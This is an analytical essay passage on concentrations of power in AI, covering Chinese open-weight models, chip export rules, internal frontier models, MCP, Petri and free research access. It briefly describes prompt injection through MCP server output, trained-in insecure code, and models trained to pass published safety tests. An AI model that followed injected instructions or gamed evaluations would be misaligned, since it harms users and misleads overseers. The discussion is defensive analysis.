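Another measure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. In the week of 3 August, its users ran 34.25 trillion tokens through Chinese models and 9.17 trillion through American ones, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but OpenRouter publishes the rankings itself. The American total had more than doubled in a week, which cut the ratio of Chinese to American use from about 6.4 to 3.7. Numbers that change so quickly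 are weak evidence of lasting market shares. They also leave out the many companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Downloads are hard to interpret too, because a single copy of a model may go unused or serve a whole company. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Sales figures therefore wouldn't include this use.

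Prices help to explain it. Moonshot charges $3 for a million tokens of new input to K3, and $0.30 for input that its machines have recently processed. It reports that more than 90% of input in coding work is charged at the lower price, which brings the average below $0.57. The House chairmen wrote that American developers struggle to match Chinese prices, which they attributed partly to state investment funds, subsidised compute and a willingness to make heavy losses.

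In one sense, published weights gave Airbnb more power. It has an assistant it can alter, it keeps its customers' data on machines in the United States, and it doesn't pay a developer for permission. The House chairmen thought such companies were instead becoming dependent on China.

### Power held by states

One government can still hold a great deal of power in a market with many competing developers if it can influence most of them. The chairmen think China is seeking this kind of power. They pointed out that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy have described the approach as combining cheap exports with products that are hard to give up.

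The chairmen compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) quoted Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who similarly warned that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition.

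DoorDash's answers make the comparison seem exaggerated. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. That is a much smaller problem than a carrier faces when it has to replace the equipment on thousands of towers. China also can't switch off a model that runs on DoorDash's own machines, or raise the price of a copy that DoorDash already has.

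China could still have influence through the training. The chairmen cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A customer might never notice the flaw, which would remain in products built on the model. Anysphere's customers didn't know that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model until an independent developer worked it out. Publishing the weights makes such flaws easier to look for, but someone has to know which model to test.

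The chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. They also wanted an American programme to develop open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) described a choice between "expensive or proprietary U.S. models and cheap, capable China-based alternatives". A good American open model would give companies a third option. Without such a model, restrictions would mostly send customers back to the closed developers.

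The United States has more direct power over open models, because it can restrict the chips that developers need. It already limited exports of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A new rule took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said it would stop this workaround (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a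 licence if they want to continue.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2023, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips are more than enough to run K3 for a large company. But if each H100 performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 of them would take almost two years to complete the training run in the table of costs. The rule therefore does little to stop people from using existing models, but it makes building their successors harder.

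Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Moonshot may still find other chips. But if the forecast is about right, American officials could delay the next version by half a year, even though they can't withdraw K3. This strongly supports Widder, Whittaker and West's point about compute.

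The same rule formally ended most of a January 2025 rule that would have placed export controls on some model weights. The government no longer tries to license weights, but it has kept its controls on chips, which it can count and which have to be made in a factory.

Countries without a frontier developer probably gain the most from open weights, but they also need chips. A ministry in Brazil with its own copy of an open model could have kept working when Anthropic switched off Fable in June. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. So although the ministry can download K3 without anyone's permission, its supplier may need Washington's permission to sell it the machines.

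Spreading power among states also isn't always good for the people who live in them. A government that wants to use AI to read its citizens' messages no longer needs an AI company's help. It can adapt an open model in secret, and the developer can't cut it off. Zuckerberg's balance of power works best when citizens have their own AI and enough compute to run it, but governments usually have much more compute.

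### Whether openness lasts

In July 2024, Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.1 models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg explained the decision in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing them didn't reduce its revenue as it would a closed developer's.

By the summer of 2026, Meta was selling access to its closed model Muse Spark and publishing only some of its other models. Zuckerberg had cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution, and he may have meant it. But his 2024 essay suggests another reason, which is that once Meta began selling access to a model, giving that model away would cost it revenue.

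Nobody can take Llama 3.1 back from the people who downloaded it, but their model gets older while their competitors buy newer ones, and open models can go out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's security team in July. By the end of that month, K3 was available, and Moonshot AI reported that it scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 46.2 for GLM-5.2. A company that depended on Meta's open models could keep using its old one but still have to find a new supplier.

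A developer tends to gain most from publishing its weights when it is behind. The leader would be giving away something customers will pay a lot for. A company in fifth place has fewer paying customers to lose, and publishing can attract users and outside developers and put pressure on the leader's prices. If the company catches up, it has the same reason to close its models that the leader had.

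Moonshot has moved a little in this direction. Its terms for K3 are stricter than those for K2, which came out a year earlier and was further from the frontier. The House chairmen also wrote that China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If it did, companies such as Airbnb could keep the versions they have but would need another source for newer ones.

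Even so, open models may not disappear. As long as several companies are trying to catch up, one of them will probably want to publish. Chipmakers also have their own reasons to pay for free models. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy may decide whether open models continue, and doubts that popular apps and the infrastructure for serving models are enough to justify the leading startups' valuations. On that view, a state could keep funding open models because they weaken American companies, regardless of what the developers prefer.

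But customers can't count on any particular developer to keep publishing its models. A business that wants to be safe from a developer's change of policy needs to be able to switch to another open model, and should test the switch before it has to make one. DoorDash's 25 model families give it some protection, though most of its suppliers might stop publishing at the same time if a single government ordered them to.

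### The models that companies keep for themselves

Power may also be concentrated in a third way, if a few people control a model much better than anything on sale and use it before outsiders know what it can do. Counts of downloads or customers wouldn't show this kind of concentration.

In the summer, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, which it had not yet released, had made advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and related fields, Axios reported. The first Astra model went on sale in September. For at least some weeks, OpenAI's staff had a research tool that nobody else could rent or download. Competitors couldn't distil it either, because they couldn't query it. Anthropic could likewise use Mythos internally during the months it withheld the model from general release.

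A lead of a few months matters more if progress speeds up. If capability doubles every *d* months and outsiders are *L* months behind, the insiders' model is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. With a six-month lag and a doubling every six months, it is twice as capable. If AI began to do most of the research and capability doubled every two months, the same lag would make it eight times as capable. A hundredfold lead, like the one Zuckerberg worries about, would take just under seven doublings within the lag. There is no agreed unit of capability, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

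Open weights help a little against this by giving competitors a better starting point and outside researchers models to work with. But the leading company can study everything open developers publish, use their ideas in its own models and publish nothing in return. Open publication may help the followers more, since they have more to learn, but it wouldn't stop a leader whose internal model had begun to improve itself.

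Competition in the public market could even hide the problem. If customers could choose among fifty good models at low prices, and no company had more than a tenth of the sales, an economist would call the market healthy. Two of those companies might still have internal models that do years of research in a month under the direction of a few executives. Their companies' shares of chatbot subscriptions would be a very poor measure of those executives' power.

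Rules for internal use address this more directly than publishing weights does. Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay a company's use of a much stronger model in its own research, and a regulator would learn from risk assessments before internal use that the model exists. Outsiders would also need to know how long the company has been using the model and who is allowed to give it orders. Embedded evaluators could find out both, and a company that wanted to show it was not hoarding power could let them publish the answers.

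## What open tools and free compute for science change

A company that won't publish the weights of its best model can still give other things away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released software that anyone may use, and in 2026 they offered scientists free subscriptions, credits and computing time. These gifts are much less dangerous than publishing a frontier model and cost the companies much less. In most cases, the company also keeps control of the model.

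### A shared way to connect AI to other software

The best-known of these tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for how AI assistants exchange messages with other programs, which Anthropic published in November 2024. For example, a library that wants AI assistants to search its catalogue can write a small program, called a server, that gives an assistant a list of available searches. When a user's question requires a search, the model picks one from the list, the assistant sends the request, and the server returns the result as text for the model to read.

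Without a shared protocol, every assistant needs its own connection to every tool, so ten assistants and 200 tools would need 2,000 connections. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers write one piece of software for each assistant and one for each tool, or 210 in total.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic had founded it with OpenAI and the payments company Block inside the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 public MCP servers and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that used the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers, who included Anthropic engineers at the time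 of the gift, still control the technical work.

Anthropic benefits when MCP spreads, because every new server makes Claude more useful without Anthropic building anything. It also charges by the token, so it earns a little whenever Claude reads what a server sends back. But its rivals gain in the same way. A business that has connected its database through MCP can replace Claude with ChatGPT without rebuilding the connection. That gives the business more bargaining power, but still no say in how either model behaves.

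MCP also gives a badly behaved agent more ways to do damage. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a document that one server returns, and the model might follow it by misusing another server.

### Safety tests that anyone can run

Anthropic released Petri, a program that tests how AI models behave, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant that discovers fraud while sorting a company's email. One AI model then plays the user and makes up the emails. The model under test responds, often over many turns, and a third model reads the conversation and scores it for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic first tried 111 such descriptions on 14 models from several companies.

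Petri runs on Inspect, free testing software that Britain's AI Security Institute published in 2024. The institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri's licence lets anyone change the situations and the scoring without Anthropic's permission. Running it still costs money, since the auditor and the judge are usually commercial models.

A company whose test becomes the standard one has some influence over what people count as safe. In Anthropic's first results, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI could at least check whether the test favoured Claude, because Anthropic had published the situations. But a developer can train its model to do well on a published test, so an outside evaluator should use the software with new situations of its own.

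Releasing Petri is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean their warnings, because the company gave up little and the release made it look responsible. The tool is still useful because outsiders can use it to test any closed model whose developer sells access. Criminals gain very little from a program that checks models for lies and flattery.

### OpenAI's free seats

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI promised 100,000 academic researchers free access to its frontier models through 2027. It wanted the benefits of such AI to reach beyond a few companies and rich laboratories, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues. Axios's *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that a seat was roughly equal to a $200-a-month Pro account.

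By 10 August, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications for the first 10,000 seats and decided to hold a lottery. Each applicant could ask for up to five places, so the share who could win ranged from about 15%, if everyone wanted all five, to about three quarters, if no one brought colleagues.

In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants, first-come, first-served. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, but provides ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription than Pro. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* reported that 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined by then. OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers, and said most participants would have stayed within the limits of Plus.

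The new plan reaches twice as many people but is probably worth much less. At the Pro price, a year's access for 100,000 researchers would have cost $240 million. If the 20,000 who had already joined keep Pro for a year and the other 180,000 get Plus at $20 a month, its long-standing American price, the total is about $91 million.

If most people didn't need Pro, this change was sensible. The heaviest users lose the most, and they may be attempting the hardest work. In July, OpenAI reported that nearly 7% of requests from researchers in the top fifth of AI use in their field were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5% for their peers.

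The list prices also overstate what OpenAI gives up. An extra subscriber costs the company only the computing that the person uses, and many of these researchers might never have paid. The July plan was part of a commitment of more than $250 million that also included $50 million for research institutions and work with the US Department of Energy. At list price, the seats alone would have used up nearly all of that total, which suggests that they cost OpenAI less.

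More than 1,800 researchers took part in OpenAI's study of the summer pilot, and those it surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. As EconoTimes noted, OpenAI did not compare them with a group working without the tools. People's estimates of their own speed can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR found that programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, so the seats probably save scientists time, but it is hard to tell how much.

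### Credits, computing time and money

Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 one-year seats in August. Lab heads at universities and non-profit institutions can apply and then add their staff. Standard seats are free, and seats with five times the usage cost $15 a month.

Researchers who need more can apply to Anthropic for up to $50,000 in credits per project, which pay for metered use of Claude. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) reports that the programme, which started in May 2025, has supported hundreds of projects, and announces partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups. Anthropic has also invited scientists and young biotechnology companies to apply for up to $50,000 in credits over six months for work on rare genetic diseases.

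The gift comes with Anthropic's safeguards. In August, Anthropic limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. It was working with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. By November, biomedical organisations could apply to use Mythos 5.2. Biologists may reasonably find these restrictions frustrating, but they are what one would expect from a company that fears its models could be misused for biological weapons.

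Google's European programme will give up to 200 researchers a share of $3 million in cloud computing credits and access to Google's scientific models, such as AlphaFold 3 for molecules and WeatherNext for weather forecasts. The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the European Commission, not Google, will choose the researchers.

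Outright gifts of money are rarer. OpenAI gave $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians examine and build on results produced by AI.

The largest pledges went to the Genesis Mission, an American government programme that uses AI to speed up research. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported in October that eleven companies had committed $2.4 billion in tools and credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy had announced more than $800 million in partner commitments of computing, model access, expertise and direct funding. Adding the two totals could count some commitments twice.

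### How large the gifts are

Anthropic's share of the Genesis pledges is $150 million over three years, or $50 million a year, according to its *Partnerships* page. At its third-quarter rate, the company takes in that much revenue in about six and a half hours.

The gift looks even smaller next to Anthropic's spending on compute. Anthropic has committed to buy at least $269 billion of compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, by Rijo's count, and the list of Calvin's criticisms in Mowshowitz puts its deals at $500 billion. The whole Genesis pledge is about 0.06% of the lower figure, but the pledge covers three years and the contracts may run for much longer. The yearly gift would be about 0.1% of yearly compute spending if the $269 billion covered five years, and about 0.2% if it covered ten. If Anthropic values the gift at the price customers pay, the gift costs the company less than its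 stated value.

A gift of $50,000 in credits lets a laboratory do a lot of work that it couldn't otherwise afford. But a company could give this much without slowing its AI development at all, so the gift is very weak evidence about whether its leaders fear what they are building.

Public funding is larger and gives scientists more choice. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission across 278 projects. But companies have a strong position here too. Wilkinson reported that large teams applying for a share of one $293 million call had to include a private partner, and that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits. Scientists who need a corporate partner have good reason to choose one that offers free credits.

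### Using a model, checking it and building one

Scientists can do quite different things with these gifts.

| Gift | Use a strong model | Look inside a model | Train a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Yes, within monthly limits | No | No |
| Credits for one company's models | Yes, on a larger scale | No | No, apart from any customising the company offers |
| Computing time | Yes, if its weights are public | Yes, if its weights are public | Yes, if there is enough time |
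| Money | Yes | Yes, if the scientist rents machines | Yes, if there is enough money |

Many scientists need only a subscription to a model. OpenAI describes three computer scientists, Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye, who used GPT-5.5 Pro to develop a proof and then checked and refined it themselves. Other researchers can verify the proof without access to the model. They can likewise read and rerun a program that a model writes to analyse data.

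Research is harder to reproduce when a model does the measuring. Suppose a museum uses a closed model to sort a million photographs of insects. If the developer changes or retires that model a year later, nobody can repeat the sorting to find out why the model confused two species. With downloaded weights, the museum could keep the exact version it used.

Researchers who study AI have the most reason to complain. According to Axios, many of them say their work requires weights and training data, and OpenAI's programme provides neither. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. That is a good reason not to publish a dangerous model, but a weaker reason to stop vetted researchers from studying the weights on the company's own machines. Both companies also forbid customers to use a model's output to build competing models, so a university can't use its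 credits to distil Claude into a model of its own.

Google DeepMind has partly opened AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them. When the company described it in *Nature* in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website with a daily limit, and many scientists objected that they couldn't check the work or build on it. That November, DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the weights, for non-commercial use only. Other groups had meanwhile started building their own versions. One version, Boltz, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is free for companies too. OpenAI now includes it among the tools it offers to researchers in its programme.

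Google's $3 million in computing credits would let scientists do more of this work themselves, though not on a large scale. An equal share for each of the 200 Europeans would be $15,000, enough to pay for about a week of training a small add-on to Kimi K3 at the prices assumed earlier. The full $3 million would cover roughly a ninth of the final run needed to train a similar model from scratch.

### Publicly owned computers

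ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained a language model called Apertus on Alps, a publicly owned supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. They released it in September 2025 with its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Outsiders can therefore study or repeat the training, as they can with the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 but not with a subscription to ChatGPT or Claude.

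The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the estimate for K3. Apertus was well behind the best closed models when it came out. Scientists who want the strongest assistant would still choose a company's model, but those who study how training shapes a model may learn more from Apertus.

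AI companies have far more computing power than public projects do. In October 2025, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google for up to a million chips, about a hundred times as many as Alps has, although the chips are of different kinds. Alps also depends on Nvidia, so public ownership doesn't remove all private control, but it does mean that no AI company decides who may use the machine or for what.

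The United States has tried to build something similar. A government task force estimated in 2023 that a National AI Research Resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. In 2024 the National Science Foundation began a pilot that combined public supercomputer time with credits and services donated by companies. The full version would have cost about as much as the $2.4 billion the eleven companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission. Scientists could have used it for research that no company wanted to support, including research critical of AI companies. They would still have had to compete for time, and a government can favour its own priorities as much as a company can.

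### Depending on the giver

The Australian National University (ANU, 2026) announced that Anthropic had donated credits worth 500,000 Australian dollars. Alex Potanin, who leads the work for ANU's School of Computing, said that student teams were already using Claude and Claude Code. He said a large first-year course would also use the credits, and another course would switch to them.

This helps students who couldn't pay for the tools themselves. But when the credits run out, the school will have to pay, find another donor or rewrite the courses, and by then its students will be used to Claude. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's free seats could likewise help the company sell to universities. Many research projects last longer than a year, but the seats last for at most one, according to OpenAI's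 *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, and a collaborator who joins late gets only the time that is left.

A national laboratory could become dependent in the same way. Anthropic wrote that its partnership with the Department of Energy could affect work at all 17 American national laboratories. Once a laboratory has built its methods around Claude, Anthropic could raise the price, or a government order could take the model away, as happened to Fable and Mythos in June. Laboratories can reduce this risk by regularly testing their work on a second model, preferably one they can run themselves. MCP makes switching models easier, though a new model may still give different answers.

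The companies also decide which kinds of scientist they help. OpenAI limits eligibility to the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering and computer science, although it says its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". The most likely reason is that it expects more discoveries in those fields, but the limit excludes many of the people best placed to study the company's influence, such as economists who study what AI does to jobs and political scientists who study the power of AI companies. Scientists who receive credits might also hesitate to criticise the company that can renew those credits. Google's arrangement is better in this respect, because the European Commission chooses the recipients.

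### Disputes over scientific credit

AI companies sell tools to scientists and also do their own science. Twice in 2026, researchers said a company had announced a result closely related to work they hadn't yet published.

The first dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid obeying these equations can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work and said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

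The other dispute is about biology. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

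An unpublished idea could reach a company if the company trains a model on scientists' conversations, if its staff read them, or if someone mentions the idea to a colleague. Two groups may also have the same idea independently, which happens often in science and probably happens more when both have powerful AI.

The companies' denials are mostly about users' conversations. If OpenAI finished training its model before Buckmaster typed the prompts, the model can't have learned from them. But Buckmaster's main complaint is that OpenAI heard about the work, and no policy on training data prevents that. Mestre's complaint is partly about how much of the discovery Anthropic should attribute to Claude, not whether anyone took the Copenhagen team's idea.

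The public evidence doesn't show that either company copied anything, but the companies hold most of the records that could settle the question. An embedded evaluator could check when training ended and who opened which transcripts, then publish the answer without revealing the scientists' ideas.

Until somebody does this, scientists who accept free access have to trust the terms. OpenAI says that by default it does not train on what researchers share through the programme. It may study how they use ChatGPT, including by combining their data with public information, but publishes only aggregate findings. A mathematician close to an important proof might prefer to run an open-weight model on a university's machines. This keeps the conversation private, but the model will probably be weaker, and people can still gossip about the work.

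### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic's contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund is far larger than its gifts to science. If this means 5% of the whole company, the shares were worth about $87 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market. A fund that spent 4% of that each year would give away $3.5 billion, seventy times the yearly pledge to the Genesis Mission.

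The gift may have cost Anthropic's owners more than it cost the company. If Anthropic issued new shares for the fund, Amodei, his colleagues and every other existing shareholder gave up some of their own wealth, because each was left with a smaller part of the company. Anthropic spent no cash in that case, so it had as much money as before to spend on chips.

The fund could share some of the wealth from AI with people who own no stock in AI companies, but it would do little to make up for widespread job losses. Divided equally among Americans, $87 billion comes to a single payment of about $260 each. The fund's value would also fall if Anthropic's share price fell.

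The fund would share Anthropic's wealth but not control of the company. Even if the fund can vote its shares, 5% of the votes would be far too few to make Anthropic delay a dangerous model or let outsiders study one. Anthropic set up a separate body for control in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company but have the power to choose a majority of its directors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received both wealth and control, with about a quarter of the company's shares and the right to appoint the company's board. The public elects neither the trustees nor the foundation's directors.

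A fund that holds Anthropic stock also has a reason to want Anthropic to grow. If regulators made the company wait before using a stronger model, the share price might fall, leaving less money for the charities the fund supports. The fund could avoid much of this conflict by selling its shares gradually and investing the money elsewhere.
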